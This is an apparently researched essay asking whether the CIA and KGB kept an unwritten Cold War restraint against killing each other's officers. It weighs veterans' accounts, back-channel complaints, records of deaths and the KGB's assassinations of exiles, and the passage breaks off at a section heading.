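# The unwritten Cold War restraint on killing rival intelligence officers

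## What the restraint was said to cover

During the Cold War, officers of the American CIA and the Soviet KGB watched, tricked and tried to recruit one another, and each government expelled the officers it caught. According to many veterans and historians, they did not kill one another. The two services signed no agreement against it, and some senior veterans deny that any such rule existed. "The restraint" here means only that the CIA and the KGB rarely or never killed each other's officers, whatever the reason.

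The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collects intelligence abroad for the United States but has no police powers. The FBI is responsible for catching foreign spies on American soil (CIA, 2018). In the Soviet Union, the Committee for State Security (KGB) both spied abroad and caught foreign spies at home. The GRU, the Main Intelligence Directorate of the Soviet General Staff, was a separate military service that also posted officers to embassies. A CIA officer in Moscow had to fear the KGB, but a KGB officer in Washington had to fear mainly the FBI. A limit on violence between the CIA and the KGB, as the restraint is usually described, would therefore have given the Soviet side little protection unless the FBI kept it too.

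### Officers, agents and defectors

An intelligence officer is a salaried employee of an intelligence service. An agent is someone, usually a citizen of the target country, whom an officer recruits to pass on secrets but who does not become an employee. The CIA uses the words this way, but journalists often don't. Time's *Episodes in a Looking-Glass War*, for example, called Martha Peterson "a CIA agent". Peterson was an officer, and the CIA sent her to Moscow in 1975 under cover of an ordinary embassy job. Her agent was Aleksandr Ogorodnik, an official in the Soviet Foreign Ministry who photographed secret documents for the Americans. A defector is an officer or official who goes over to the other side, as the KGB officer Oleg Lyalin did in Britain in 1971.

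The restraint on killing was said to cover officers. Agents had no such protection, and Peterson's case shows the difference. According to *TRIGON*, an official CIA account named after Ogorodnik's code name, the KGB arrested Ogorodnik in June 1977 and he killed himself with a poison capsule the CIA had given him at his request. About three weeks later, the KGB ambushed Peterson at a Moscow railway bridge where she had just left a package for him. Her captors questioned her for several hours, and the Soviet government sent her home.

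A better documented case followed in 1985. Adolf Tolkachev worked at a Soviet military research institute and had for years passed the CIA material on radar and fighter aircraft. On 13 June a CIA officer went to meet him, and more than a dozen KGB men in camouflage jumped out of the bushes. Barry Royden writes in a history for the CIA that they pinned the officer down and searched him thoroughly but did not abuse him. They held him from 9:40 in the evening until 12:20. Royden does not name the officer, but the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Charge U.S. Diplomat With Espionage, Order His Ouster* identified him at the time as Paul M. Stombaugh, a second secretary at the embassy. He and his family left the country the following week.

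Tolkachev was already in KGB hands. At a meeting of the Politburo, the Soviet ruling committee, on 25 September 1986, KGB chief Viktor Chebrikov told Mikhail Gorbachev that Tolkachev had been executed the day before. Chebrikov said the penalty for espionage was death or 15 years in prison. The transcript, which the National Security Archive (2016) published in Russian and English, is unusually good evidence for this subject because it records Soviet leaders talking among themselves rather than a veteran's memories decades later.

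Tolkachev was one of many. On the day the KGB seized Stombaugh, the CIA officer Aldrich Ames sold it the names of more than a dozen Soviet agents, some of them military and intelligence officers, according to an article in the CIA's journal. Time's *VICTIMS OF ALDRICH AMES* reports that ten of the agents he exposed were executed. Ames later defended himself by saying that these people "knew they were risking prison or death", as quoted in The Cipher Brief. His statement describes what an agent could expect, though it is worthless as an excuse.

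Sergei Motorin, one of the agents Ames betrayed, was a KGB major. Like Ames, he was an officer of one service and an agent of the other side. A state that punishes its own officer for treason, however brutally, has not attacked a rival's officer. A death counts against the restraint only if the victim was an officer of one service and the rival service killed them or had them killed.

It is less clear whether the restraint covered defectors, because they are former officers and the service that might want revenge is their own. Some writers include them. Galeotti (2018), in *Former Russian Spy Scandal Suggests the Old Espionage Rules Are Breaking Down*, wrote of a breakdown in "the old etiquette of espionage" after someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. Others include relatives. After the same poisoning, Nikolai Kovalyov,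 a former head of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, said that an "unwritten law" gave immunity to an operative's family, as The Moscow Times reported. Soviet attacks on defectors and exiles are well attested, so the wider claim does not accurately describe the Cold War, and only the narrower claim about serving officers of the rival service is worth testing.

### Diplomatic cover and expulsion

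Many of those officers worked under diplomatic cover, meaning their government accredited them as diplomats. Chris Costa, a former US Army intelligence officer, told PoliticsHome that such people handle passports or visas during the day and spy in the evening. The cover gives them a reason to be in the country and, more importantly here, immunity from jail and prosecution by the host government. If that government objects to what they are doing, it can declare them *persona non grata* (unwelcome) and expel them. Only the sending government can waive the immunity, and Riehle (2023) writes in *Soviet and Russian Diplomatic Expulsions* that this never happens for a charge of espionage.

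Immunity did not rule out a brief, rough detention. When FBI agents caught the Soviet air attaché Izmaylov, a military intelligence officer, in June 1986, he took a swing at them and said he was lost and looking for a fishing hole. The agents handed him over to embassy officials after confirming his status, Stars and Stripes (1986) reported.

The rules on immunity are old, and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations codified them in 1961. States mostly keep them because every state both sends and receives diplomats. The legal scholar Denza, in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, describes a country's representatives abroad as "in a sense hostages", who may suffer if their government mistreats foreign diplomats in its capital.

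Expulsion was common. Riehle, a former US counterintelligence analyst, counted more than 1,500 Soviet officials expelled by at least 79 countries between 1946 and 1991, most of them KGB or GRU officers. In 1983 alone, 26 countries expelled over 200. The true total is higher because governments often expelled people quietly. Of the 94 Soviet officials on a declassified American list covering 1946 to 1983, 24 left without any public announcement. Moscow also expelled Americans. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Denounces U.S. Expulsion of Diplomat* lists three American embassy officials who left on spying charges in the eleven months from June 1985.

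When a country expelled intelligence officers, the other side usually responded in kind, so the expelling country lost officers of its own. In the autumn of 1986 the United States expelled 25 Soviet officers, Moscow replied with expulsions, and Washington expelled 55 more. Even so, a government could legally remove a rival officer at any time and did not need to use violence.

An officer without diplomatic status had no such guarantee. Vladimir Galkin, who had retired from the KGB in 1992, flew to the United States in October 1996 for a trade show in New Jersey. The FBI arrested him on arrival and charged him with espionage because he had once directed, from Moscow, an attempt to steal information on an American antimissile system. The Los Angeles Times' *Honor Among Spies* reported that the CIA and the State Department disagreed with the FBI's approach. Host governments could imprison people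 outside the diplomatic corps but sometimes expelled them instead; Riehle's count includes employees of the airline Aeroflot and of Soviet news outlets.

Written law partly supported the restraint. No text mentioned spies, but diplomatic law made accredited diplomats inviolable, and officers under diplomatic cover were formally diplomats. A further treaty in 1973 obliged states to prosecute or extradite people who murdered, kidnapped or attacked diplomats. The international lawyer Wood, in *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of Crimes against Internationally Protected Persons*, traces the treaty to a series of kidnappings and killings that began in the late 1960s and judges it more important as a symbol than in practice. It was drafted in response to terrorism, not with the CIA and the KGB in mind.

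The Vienna Convention places duties chiefly on the host government. Those duties explain a good deal about why the KGB sent Peterson and Stombaugh home from Moscow, but less about how KGB and CIA officers treated each other in third countries, where neither government was the host. Incidents in third countries are therefore a better test of whether anything beyond diplomatic law restrained the two services.

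### Two meanings of "Moscow rules"

People who write about the restraint often call it the "Moscow rules", a phrase better known for a largely unrelated meaning.

Tony Mendez, a chief of disguise at the CIA, used the term "Moscow Rules" for the working habits of officers who had to operate in Moscow under constant surveillance. The International Spy Museum's *The Moscow Rules* reproduces ten of them, including assuming nothing, trusting one's gut, varying one's pattern and staying within one's cover. In an interview in WSKG's *'Moscow Rules'* (2019), Jonna Mendez, his wife and a later chief of disguise, said that an officer was never alone and trusted nobody, not even the woman sweeping out the restroom. The rules are one side's advice to its own officers on how not to get caught. Only one item on the list, "Do not harass the opposition", concerns how to treat the KGB, and it makes sense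 as tradecraft because a surveillance team that an officer has humiliated is likely to watch that officer more closely.

Jack Devine, another CIA veteran, uses the term "Moscow rules" differently. *Are Cold War Spy-Craft Norms Fading?*, his interview with Masters after the Skripal poisoning, presents the rules as a "gentlemen's agreement" between the American and Russian services, going back roughly to Stalin's time. Devine says the two sides agreed not to attack each other physically, counterfeit each other's currency or meddle in each other's internal politics.

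Mendez's Moscow Rules are easy to confuse with the gentlemen's agreement because he, too, stressed that "no one had written them down". Intel Today's *The Spying Game* (2020) puts that remark directly above a nearly word-for-word copy of Devine's description of the agreement, as though both men had the same rules in mind. Spyscape's *Moscow Rules* adds Devine's prohibitions to Mendez's list. The phrase "Moscow Rules" in a memoir or a museum shop is not evidence that the CIA and the KGB had an arrangement, since Mendez's habits would have been just as useful without one.

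### Four things the claim could mean

Even in Devine's sense, "they had a rule" is ambiguous. It could mean any of four things, and they need different evidence.

| Reading | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern | The services seldom or never killed each other's officers | A reliable record of officers' deaths, suspicious accidents included |
| Self-interest | Each side held back because a killing would cost it more than it gained | Records or testimony from people who considered a killing and dropped it because of the likely reply |
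| A shared expectation | Each side knew of a limit, expected the other to keep it, and kept it partly for that reason | Signs of the limit on both sides, ideally from the time: instructions, complaints about a breach, excuses |
| An explicit agreement | Representatives of the two services stated the limit to each other and accepted it | A document, or matching accounts from both sides of who said what, and when |

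The pattern, that rival services never or rarely killed each other's officers, is the easiest part to state but still hard to prove. A competent service that killed a rival officer would try to make the death look like a heart attack or a car crash, so a lack of known killings may only mean that they were well hidden. One proven killing would disprove the claim that this never happened, but such killings could still have been rare.

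Peterson leans toward self-interest as the explanation. Asked why the KGB had not beaten her, she told Salt Magazine's *Spy vs. Spy* that "it was tit for tat" and that the FBI would have picked up a Soviet officer and done the same. Her explanation is sensible, and she was there, but she was guessing at her captors' reasons, and her answer concerns a beating in custody rather than an assassination.

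Self-interest and a shared expectation are hard to tell apart from outside because they usually produce the same behaviour. They can lead to different behaviour when a service thinks it can conceal its role in a killing. If only fear of retaliation restrained the KGB, it had no reason to spare a CIA officer whose death would pass for an accident, but it had some reason to if it also thought it was keeping a bargain. After a breach, a side that had relied on a common limit would complain that the other had broken it, rather than only retaliate.

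From here on, "the understanding" means the shared expectation, and most of those who speak of a gentlemen's agreement seem to have something like it in mind. Some Russian statements also suggest it. When the FBI arrested Galkin, the Russian Foreign Ministry reminded Washington of what the Los Angeles Times called an "unwritten agreement" that neither side would "bump off" the other, and Kovalyov spoke of a similar "unwritten law" about families. Both statements came after the Cold War from officials defending a Russian or Russia itself, so they are weak evidence of what the KGB believed in 1960 or 1975. In his interview, Devine credits not only a gentlemen's agreement but also "self-imposed" norms and American law, which would have restrained the CIA whatever it expected of the KGB.

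Two officials could have made an explicit agreement in conversation, without a treaty or a signature. In 1983, according to The Intercept (2018), the KGB approached Carl Gebhardt, the CIA's station chief in Moscow, and proposed a secret channel for avoiding needless trouble between the services. The Moscow Times reported that the contacts became formal enough for a secure telephone line between the two headquarters, and that by 1990 they included talk of reducing operations against each other. A promise not to kill officers would have fitted naturally into such conversations, but the existence of the line does not show that anyone made one. An agreement made in 1983 also could not explain restraint in the three decades before.

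## The case that there was an understanding

In Masters and Devine, a written interview, Jack Devine dates the start of the arrangement to roughly the Stalin era, long before the secret channel of 1983. He says it operated under the threat of mutually assured destruction, the prospect that a nuclear war would destroy both countries. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because the CIA was founded in 1947, Stalin died in 1953, and for most of the years between, the Soviet Union had no means of destroying the United States. Devine joined the CIA in 1967, so he heard whatever he knows about the beginning from older colleagues.

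Devine is a better witness for the later decades. In the 1990s he was for a time acting head of the CIA's foreign operations, and someone in that job would probably have heard if the agency believed the KGB had murdered one of its officers. He says Soviet and Russian intelligence used assassination many times but "to my knowledge" never against CIA personnel. He also says the CIA has not targeted hostile intelligence officers since the Church Committee, the Senate inquiry into the agency's abuses in the mid-1970s, but that assurance doesn't cover the first half of the Cold War.

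Devine was also promoting a proposal. He wanted Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and their intelligence chiefs to hold frank talks about "reinstating some form of Moscow rules", which sounds better if the rules once worked. In the same interview, he reports that the Politburo scrapped many of the KGB's most lethal schemes before anyone carried them out, which suggests that the restraint may have come partly from Soviet leaders' own caution rather than a bargain.

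### Other veterans

Haviland Smith, a CIA officer who served in Prague, Berlin and Beirut before retiring in 1980, had less to argue for. In an interview about his career for his old college's magazine, he told Urstadt (2008), in *Cold Warrior*, that there had been a kind of gentlemen's agreement in Eastern Europe against violence between operatives. "Something had happened early on in Vienna," he said, though he was not sure what, and a tacit agreement followed that "there wouldn't be any rough stuff". Smith joined the CIA in 1956, so if "early on" means during the Allied occupation of Vienna, which ended in 1955, he too was passing on what others had told him.

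Still, his account does not look like a copy of Devine's. It has a different origin, covers a smaller area and concerns only violence.

Smith added that the Middle East was different, especially after the Six-Day War of 1967. His example is a teenager who fired an AK-47 at him during a funeral in Beirut, which shows that the city was dangerous but is not evidence about the KGB. His dealings with the KGB there were friendly. Rem Krasilnikov, its head of counterintelligence in Beirut, came to dinner with his wife, and the two men openly acknowledged what they did for a living. The next day Smith would write a report on the meal, and he assumed Krasilnikov did the same. Lebanon was a third country, so the episode is consistent with an understanding that went beyond diplomatic law. But Smith believed it was the only real friendship between a CIA and a KGB officer, so it can hardly be treated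 as typical.

Viktor Cherkashin, a KGB officer from 1952 to 1991, also worked against the CIA in Lebanon. He spent months preparing to entrap a CIA officer there by bugging an apartment the man used for secret work, befriending his cleaning lady and having him photographed. Years later Cherkashin travelled to Bonn and used the material to try to recruit him, but the officer refused. Cherkashin says that in nearly forty years he never learned how to kidnap or assassinate anyone. He was describing his own career from memory, and would not necessarily have known what other departments did. His story does show that the KGB wanted to recruit this CIA officer, and so needed him alive.

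Milton Bearden and Burton Gerber each ran the CIA division responsible for the Soviet Union in the 1980s. *Главный противник*, the Russian edition of Bearden and Risen's history *The Main Enemy*, uses "Moscow rules" for the conditions of a training course. For six weeks, young officers bound for Moscow, Warsaw or Prague practised on the streets of Washington while FBI teams played the KGB. Sometimes the FBI ambushed trainees, arrested them roughly on a pretended suspicion of drug dealing and questioned them for hours to see whether they would admit to working for the CIA. Husbands and wives took the course too, according to The Moscow Times (2013).

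The course is indirect evidence of what the CIA expected. Bearden and Risen list constant surveillance and the threat of exposure and arrest among the strains of a Moscow posting, but not murder. Gerber lit a candle in church for each of his agents whom the KGB had caught. Agents, unlike CIA officers, faced execution. Diplomatic immunity would explain most of the officers' confidence, even without an understanding between the services. The book also has limits as a source. Its dialogue comes from the memories of people who were present, nearly all its cables are reconstructions, and the CIA reviewed Bearden's half of the manuscript and asked for small changes.

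By the time these veterans published, many of them had become friends. Cherkashin thanks Bearden and Jack Platt, who ran the training course, for their help with his memoir. Bearden and Risen told their Russian readers in 2004 that the old adversaries were becoming colleagues, and they repeated a KGB general's toast to the men and women of "our profession". Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had spied for Britain, was less approving in *Who Has Really Won?*, his review of their book. He noted a photograph of Bearden embracing Krasilnikov, whom he called "a man with more than a few lives on his conscience". Men who have made peace may well remember their old contest as more honourable than it was, and their agreement is weaker evidence once they have discussed their memories with each other.

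The Herald quotes Mark Galeotti, a scholar of the Russian security services rather than a participant, as saying that the Cold War had "an understanding about what was and what was not acceptable". It also reports that Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, disagrees. In his own article, Galeotti says the old rules survived mainly in the GRU and the SVR, the foreign intelligence service that grew out of the KGB's espionage arm. He writes that the FSB neither knows nor cares about them. He names no meeting or instruction that created the rules.

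His version also covers former spies, who he says were not usually targets unless they were still working for the other side. Gulf News' *Drinking from Moscow's poisoned chalice* says the unwritten rules also protected defectors in both directions. The KGB's pursuit of its own defectors contradicts that claim. The accounts overlap only on violence between serving officers, though a limit that both services knew and relied on should have had a clearer scope.

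### The trouble with Devine's list

Devine says the agreement also ruled out political meddling, but he is wrong on that point. In *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'* (1982), John Barron reported that the KGB's leaders were preoccupied "as never before" with active measures, the Soviet term for covert influence operations such as forgeries and front organisations. Barron was a journalist hostile to the KGB, but nobody seriously disputes that it ran such operations. The CIA secretly paid for Radio Liberty, which broadcast to Soviet listeners, until the early 1970s. Devine himself, a few lines after describing the agreement, lists propaganda, support for political opponents and coup plotting among the traditional tools of the trade.

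A witness who is this wrong about one part of an agreement deserves less trust on the others. The best defence of him is that he may have added a recent grievance to his account of an old rule. He was speaking in 2018, when Russian interference in the 2016 American election was still in the news, and he complains about election meddling in the same interview. Two services could also have kept the limit on killing while ignoring the one on political interference, because a murder is easy to recognise but there is no clear point at which a radio broadcast becomes interference. Smith mentions only violence, so his account does not depend on the rest of the list.

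The reply saves the possibility that Devine is right about violence, but not his authority on the point.

### Complaints between the services

A complaint made to the rival service at the time would be better evidence than any of this testimony. A retired officer who describes a code of honour decades later risks little, and few readers can check his account. Someone complaining to the rival service would have to tell it what it had done wrong, when it knew whether the charge was true, and would have little reason to complain unless he expected its officers to see the act as wrong. The complaint would also leave records in both services' files.

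Pincus (1999), in *20 Years of Back Channels Between Intelligence Agencies*, reports that the American and Soviet services met secretly when one side feared that the other had wandered "out of bounds", and describes several of these complaints. The Moscow Times carried the same report, so the two count as one source. Pincus's informants were mostly anonymous and seem to have been American, and some of the events were more than twenty years old when they spoke. The public account is therefore the American memory of these complaints, without the KGB's version.

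The earliest example came after gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, in December 1975. William Colby, the CIA's director, told his officers to meet the KGB and find out whether it had been involved. Colby left the post at the end of January 1976, so he must have given the order within weeks of the killing. At the meeting in Vienna, the Americans "made it clear we won't stand for it". The senior KGB officer was angry, but the KGB "remembered the representation", one source said. The KGB was not responsible. Pincus blames a Cypriot terrorist group, but the killers belonged to the Greek group 17 November.

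Colby would hardly have sent anyone to ask if he had been certain that the KGB did not do such things. His officers' words were also closer to a threat than to a reminder of a rule, and a service that relied only on fear of retaliation would have said much the same. The KGB officer may have been angry because he found the suspicion insulting, or simply because he disliked the threat.

In 1984 kidnappers seized William Buckley, the CIA's station chief in Beirut. William Casey, by then the director, ordered another meeting in Vienna, this time to ask whether the Soviets could help find out what had happened. One of Pincus's sources said there was no evidence of KGB involvement. Casey evidently thought the KGB might help a rival officer in trouble, which is some sign of a common interest, though he had little to lose by asking.

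Describing the Soviet complaint, a retired senior CIA official told Pincus that the Soviets had "persuaded themselves we were drugging and kidnapping their officers". The official added that one of those officers had been killed in Peru "and they thought we had been too aggressive".

The first part of the complaint closely resembles the story told by Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB colonel who defected to the Americans in Italy in August 1985 and returned to the Soviets that November. At press conferences in Washington and Moscow, he said that the CIA had kidnapped him in Rome, held him in isolation for three months and drugged him. Gordievsky writes that Yurchenko saved his life only by cooperating with Soviet propaganda. Pincus does not connect Yurchenko with the complaint, but the timing is also about right. The KGB had a reason to prefer this version, since a kidnapped colonel embarrassed it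 less than a defector. If its leaders knew the story was false, they were using the channel to gain a rhetorical advantage. If they believed it, as the retired CIA official thought, they were objecting to treatment they considered out of bounds, as one would expect from a service that relied on a shared limit.

The death in Peru is harder to judge because Pincus gives no name, date or cause. It evidently did not happen in the best-known violence against Soviet officials there, the 1986 guerrilla attack on the Soviet embassy in Lima. The only person killed in that attack was one of the attackers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suspected Peru Rebels Attack Soviet Embassy; 1 Killed, 1 Captured*. "Too aggressive" could describe a murder, but it could equally describe a recruitment attempt that went wrong and ended in an accident or a suicide. If the CIA killed a Soviet officer in Peru,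 the best example of the KGB complaining about a death is also an example of the CIA breaking the restraint.

Public accusations are weaker evidence than private ones because they are made for the public. In June 1978, for instance, a year after sending Martha Peterson home from Moscow, the Soviet government accused her of supplying poison for the murder of an "innocent Soviet citizen" who had got in the way of a CIA spy ring. Moscow identified neither the victim nor the killer (Klose 1978, *Soviets Allege In Spy Killing American's Role*). Even if true, the charge did not concern the killing of an intelligence officer.

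The best-documented complaint came after the Cold War, over the FBI's arrest of Vladimir Galkin in 1996. Moscow cited the unwritten agreement and also made threats. The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Again Demands Release of Former Spy* (1996) reported that a spokeswoman for the SVR warned that "our patience is not unlimited". The FSB drew up a list of Americans to arrest if Washington kept Galkin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-KGB Agent Detained by U.S. Returns to Moscow*, and the Russian prime minister raised the case with Vice President Al Gore.

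About two weeks after the arrest, the Americans gave way and dropped the charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of the Justice Department Regarding Vladimir Galkin* (1996) says that the CIA knew of the planned arrest and ultimately did not object, but later concluded that dropping the charges would serve the national interest. The Associated Press report in The Spokesman-Review, *U.S. Drops Charges Against Ex-Kgb Agent*, attributes the reversal to CIA director John Deutch's fear that Russia would expel American officers or arrest retired ones visiting privately.

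So a state invoked an unwritten rule and got what it wanted, but it seems to have succeeded mainly because of the threat. Like Devine, the ministry also added to the limit on killing a second limit that the Cold War record does not support. As the Los Angeles Times reported the rule, neither side would kill the other's spies "or put them on trial". Yet in 1957 an American court had convicted Rudolf Abel, a KGB officer living in New York under a false identity.

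### The record of deaths

The CIA carves a star into a marble wall at its headquarters for each employee who died in the line of duty. There were 140 stars in 2024, some for people whose names are still secret. The total covers the agency's whole history and includes accidents, so it is far larger than the number of officers murdered by any enemy during the Cold War. The first star honours Douglas Mackiernan, whom Tibetan border guards shot in 1950. Others died in air crashes or in the wars in Southeast Asia. The April 1983 bombing of the American embassy in Beirut killed eight CIA employees. Welch has a star, and so does Buckley, who died in captivity.

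None of the publicly explained deaths from the Cold War is firmly attributed to the KGB. This agrees with Devine's account, and the CIA had little reason to protect the KGB's reputation. The CIA's *Soviet Use of Assassination and Kidnapping* (1964), an internal study since made public, says a full list of the KGB's victims would be very long. Its opening summary mentions Soviet citizens, émigrés and "even foreign nationals", but not Western intelligence officers as a group.

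The KGB had many opportunities to kill CIA officers. It knew who many of them were, as the dinners in Beirut show. Philip Agee, a CIA officer who turned against the agency, offered his services to the KGB, but its station chief took him for a double agent and turned him away. Agee went to the Cubans, who passed his information on to Moscow, including, according to The Interpreter's *KGB Training Manuals Revealed*, the names of 250 covert CIA operatives in the Americas. The Americans had many chances too. Barron put the number of KGB officers abroad at about 5,000 in 1982, and Western governments knew enough of them to expel hundreds. With so many identified officers within reach for four decades, a policy of killing them would probably have left at least a few clear cases.

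A well-disguised murder might be missing from the CIA's Memorial Wall, because the agency might never have counted it as a death in the line of duty. The record is therefore strong evidence against frequent killing but much weaker evidence against a single hidden one.

There is no comparable public count of KGB and GRU officers who died abroad. Such a count would need to give their names, postings and causes of death, and above all identify the cases in which Moscow suspected the CIA. It would include the officer who died in Peru. Without it, the claim that the CIA spared Soviet officers rests mainly on the word of CIA veterans and on the lack of a proven case in which the CIA killed one.

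## The case that there was no rule

The veterans who remember a gentlemen's agreement are mostly Americans. Oleg Kalugin, a former major general who headed the KGB's foreign counterintelligence, told the Guardian after the Skripal poisoning in 2018 that he was "not familiar with any such" etiquette among spies and that there was "only one rule: to win" (reprinted by Intel Today). His department worked against rival services abroad, above all the CIA, so a limit on what the KGB could do to CIA officers would have mattered to it more than to almost any other department.

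Chris Costa, a former US Army intelligence officer, said it would be very dangerous to assume that there were rules, and pointed to "people being beaten up, roughed up". The historian Rory Cormac has called the period brutal.

Costa's examples cast doubt on Haviland Smith's memory of an agreement against any rough stuff, but they involve beatings, so they don't show that there was no rule against killing. Costa's warning is also weak evidence, because an officer would be foolish to stake his life on the other side keeping a rule even if one existed. The record of whom the KGB killed is a better argument for the sceptics.

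### How the KGB organised its killings

The CIA's 1964 study, *Soviet Use of Assassination and Kidnapping*, describes how the KGB carried out killings and other violent operations, which its officers called "wet affairs". CIA counterintelligence researchers wrote it for the Warren Commission, which was investigating President Kennedy's murder, so they had good reason to include any Western official whom the KGB had murdered. They drew on defectors and on investigations of suspected Soviet operations since the Second World War. They reported that the KGB's killing unit counted foreign political leaders among its targets, but they found no proof that any Western leader had been a victim.

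The unit was the Thirteenth Department of the First Chief Directorate, the KGB's foreign intelligence arm. According to the CIA study, it had about 50 to 60 experienced staff in Moscow, perhaps 20 to 30 more in East Germany, and support officers at KGB stations in Western countries. A station chief knew whom the department was targeting in his country but not which undercover agents it was using. A separate Emigré Department directed operations against Soviet exiles, and the CIA believed the two departments jointly killed exiles. The Thirteenth's officers did not discuss their experience with others, and its papers did not circulate.

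The department mainly targeted the United States and its allies, and the CIA believed that one section dealt only with America. The study mentions no exemption for CIA officers. This slightly supports the sceptics, although by 1964 the department was putting more effort into planning sabotage than into killing individuals.

### The victims

In February 1954 Moscow sent Nikolai Khokhlov, a state security captain, to West Germany to supervise the murder of Georgiy Okolovich, who led the émigré organisation NTS. Two German agents were to do the killing. Moscow had forbidden Khokhlov to do it himself, partly because using Germans would make the Soviet role harder to prove. Khokhlov warned Okolovich and defected. Three years later he fell severely ill at a meeting in Frankfurt but survived. The CIA thought there was a strong possibility that Soviet intelligence had poisoned him.

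Bogdan Stashynsky did carry out his orders. In October 1957 he passed the Ukrainian exile writer Lev Rebet on a staircase in Munich, sprayed poison into his face from a metal tube wrapped in newspaper, and kept walking. Rebet appeared to have died of a heart attack. Two years later Stashynsky used a double-barrelled version of the weapon on Stepan Bandera, a leader of the Ukrainian nationalist movement. In 1961 he surrendered to the West German authorities and confessed. The court that tried him held the Soviet government responsible for Bandera's murder, according to The Insider's *A global kill list*.

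The KGB passed off Rebet's murder as a natural death for four years, until the killer defected. Khokhlov had defected seven years before him. Oleg Lyalin, who defected in 1971, belonged to the KGB's Department V, and a book review published by the CIA (2026) describes his mission there as sabotage and assassination. A campaign of disguised murders against CIA officers would have had to stay hidden from all three men, or the services that questioned them would have had to keep it secret.

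Georgi Markov, a Bulgarian writer who broadcast for the BBC, died in London in September 1978, four days after an attacker injected him with ricin, a poison. In 1990 the Bulgarian authorities admitted that Todor Zhivkov, Bulgaria's leader in 1978, had ordered the murder, The Independent reported. Kalugin says that he was at the meeting where senior KGB officers discussed Bulgaria's request for help, and that KGB chief Yuri Andropov approved the request. The KGB then supplied the poison and the device, according to The Insider. Gordievsky separately said the KGB was involved. Bulgarian investigators closed their inquiry in 2013 without charging anyone and blamed the destruction of many documents, according to RFE/RL.

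The Bulgarians killed Markov, and the KGB supplied them. Moscow had used allied services in a similar way before. In 1952 East German agents kidnapped Walter Linse, an anti-communist lawyer, from West Berlin with Soviet approval, and he died in Soviet custody. Ion Mihai Pacepa, a Romanian general who defected in 1978, claimed that Moscow had never given up assassination and had only become more careful, often working through proxies, people or groups who carry out violence for a state so that it can deny involvement.

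Two other attacks in the CIA study came closer to Americans. In 1955 Lisa Stein, an interviewer for the American radio station RIAS, ate poisoned candy while meeting someone she trusted at a West Berlin café. The plan was for her to collapse on the way home and for a car to pick her up, but she fell ill too near her door and neighbours helped her. In November 1959 someone put atropine, which can kill, in the salt shakers of the cafeteria at Radio Free Europe. The CIA financed the station in its early years, as Kalugin noted in an interview with RFE/RL. The study does not name the poisoner. If it was a Soviet-bloc service, it could not control who used the salt, and any CIA officer eating there was as exposed as the émigré staff.

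### From the victims to the sceptical argument

The KGB could kill people in the West, and its leaders were sometimes willing to order it. Most of the known victims were exile leaders, defectors and dissidents whom the communist governments of their home countries regarded as traitors or dangerous opponents. They were hard to replace because Bandera had a following, a defector knew secrets, and Bulgarians listened to the BBC to hear Markov himself. A killing could also frighten other exiles into silence, which the CIA thought was sometimes the purpose.

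Killing a CIA officer would have achieved little of this. The agency could replace him, and its files would still hold most of what he knew. A living officer might lead a surveillance team to his agents or even accept an offer of recruitment, as Cherkashin hoped in Lebanon. The sceptics conclude that the KGB spared CIA officers because it had little to gain from killing them, not because a rule forbade it.

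Petr Deryabin, who defected from Soviet state security in 1954, reasoned in much this way. According to the CIA study, he thought the assassination of an Allied official "highly unlikely and probably unprofitable". He also doubted that Moscow would try to kidnap American officials unless they were particularly knowledgeable. His testimony is probably the best on the sceptical side, because he had recently belonged to the service he was describing and spoke decades before the veterans' memoirs. If an agreement had existed since Stalin's time, as Devine says, one might expect Deryabin to have mentioned it, but the CIA's summary of his views contains only a calculation of costs and benefits. Still, he could not know how the KGB would behave in the 1970s, and "Allied official" covers many people who were not intelligence officers.

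The KGB also rarely killed defectors, though no rule protected them. Riehle's *The “KGB Wanted List” and the Evolving Soviet Pursuit of Defectors* examines the books of wanted people that the KGB sent to its stations. The 1979 edition has 800 entries, including 167 people whom Soviet courts had sentenced to death in their absence. Yet Riehle concludes that the KGB probably targeted only a small number of defectors for assassination after the Second World War. He thinks the publicity around Khokhlov and Stashynsky made Soviet leaders more cautious.

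The KGB kept some interest in killing defectors. In November 1962 its chairman, Vladimir Semichastny, approved a plan to kill Khokhlov, Stashynsky and two other "particularly dangerous traitors", Anatoliy Golitsyn and Igor Gouzenko, according to the encyclopaedia article *Anatoliy Golitsyn*. Gouzenko, a Soviet military intelligence officer, had defected in Canada in 1945 and was still alive when the KGB closed his case in the 1980s. Kalugin recalled Andropov saying in the 1970s that the KGB should leave the old defectors alone, but that he would approve the execution of Lyalin or Yuri Nosenko, another KGB defector, if his officers could find them.

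So the KGB seldom managed to kill even people whom Soviet courts had condemned to death. If the rarity of killings were enough to prove a rule protecting CIA officers, it would also prove one protecting defectors, which is absurd. More recent figures show that other states, too, seldom try to kill the people they target abroad. *Killing in the Name of the State* (Trenta and Avramov, 2026) cites a database of more than 1,177 acts of repression by governments against people abroad, of which 83, about 7 percent, were assassinations or attempts.

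A serious weakness of the comparison is that Western governments protected defectors, and the KGB often did not know where they lived. These obstacles could explain why it killed few defectors, but not why it didn't kill the rival officers it met at diplomatic receptions. The sceptics therefore cannot rely on the rarity of killings alone, and also need Deryabin's claim that killing a rival officer would not have been worthwhile.

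If he was right, almost no CIA officers would have been murdered whether or not there was a rule. Since the absence of killings is about equally likely in either case, it should hardly change anyone's mind. The informative cases are those in which a killing would have been worthwhile, for instance because an officer was doing unusual damage in a city where an accident was easy to arrange. Restraint in such cases would make a rule more plausible. A decision to go ahead, or to stop only because the plan was impractical, would support the sceptics.

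There may also have been a general limit on killing state officials, including spies. Trenta and Avramov describe Keating's research on how membership in international society protects a state's officials from assassination, or at least causes a greater outcry when someone kills them. That protection would cover an agriculture attaché as well as a CIA officer. Governments did not apply it consistently, since the CIA plotted to kill Fidel Castro. But the KGB could have worried about the outcry without any arrangement with the CIA, so a sceptic can accept that this limit existed and still deny that intelligence officers had a code of their own.

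### What Kalugin was denying

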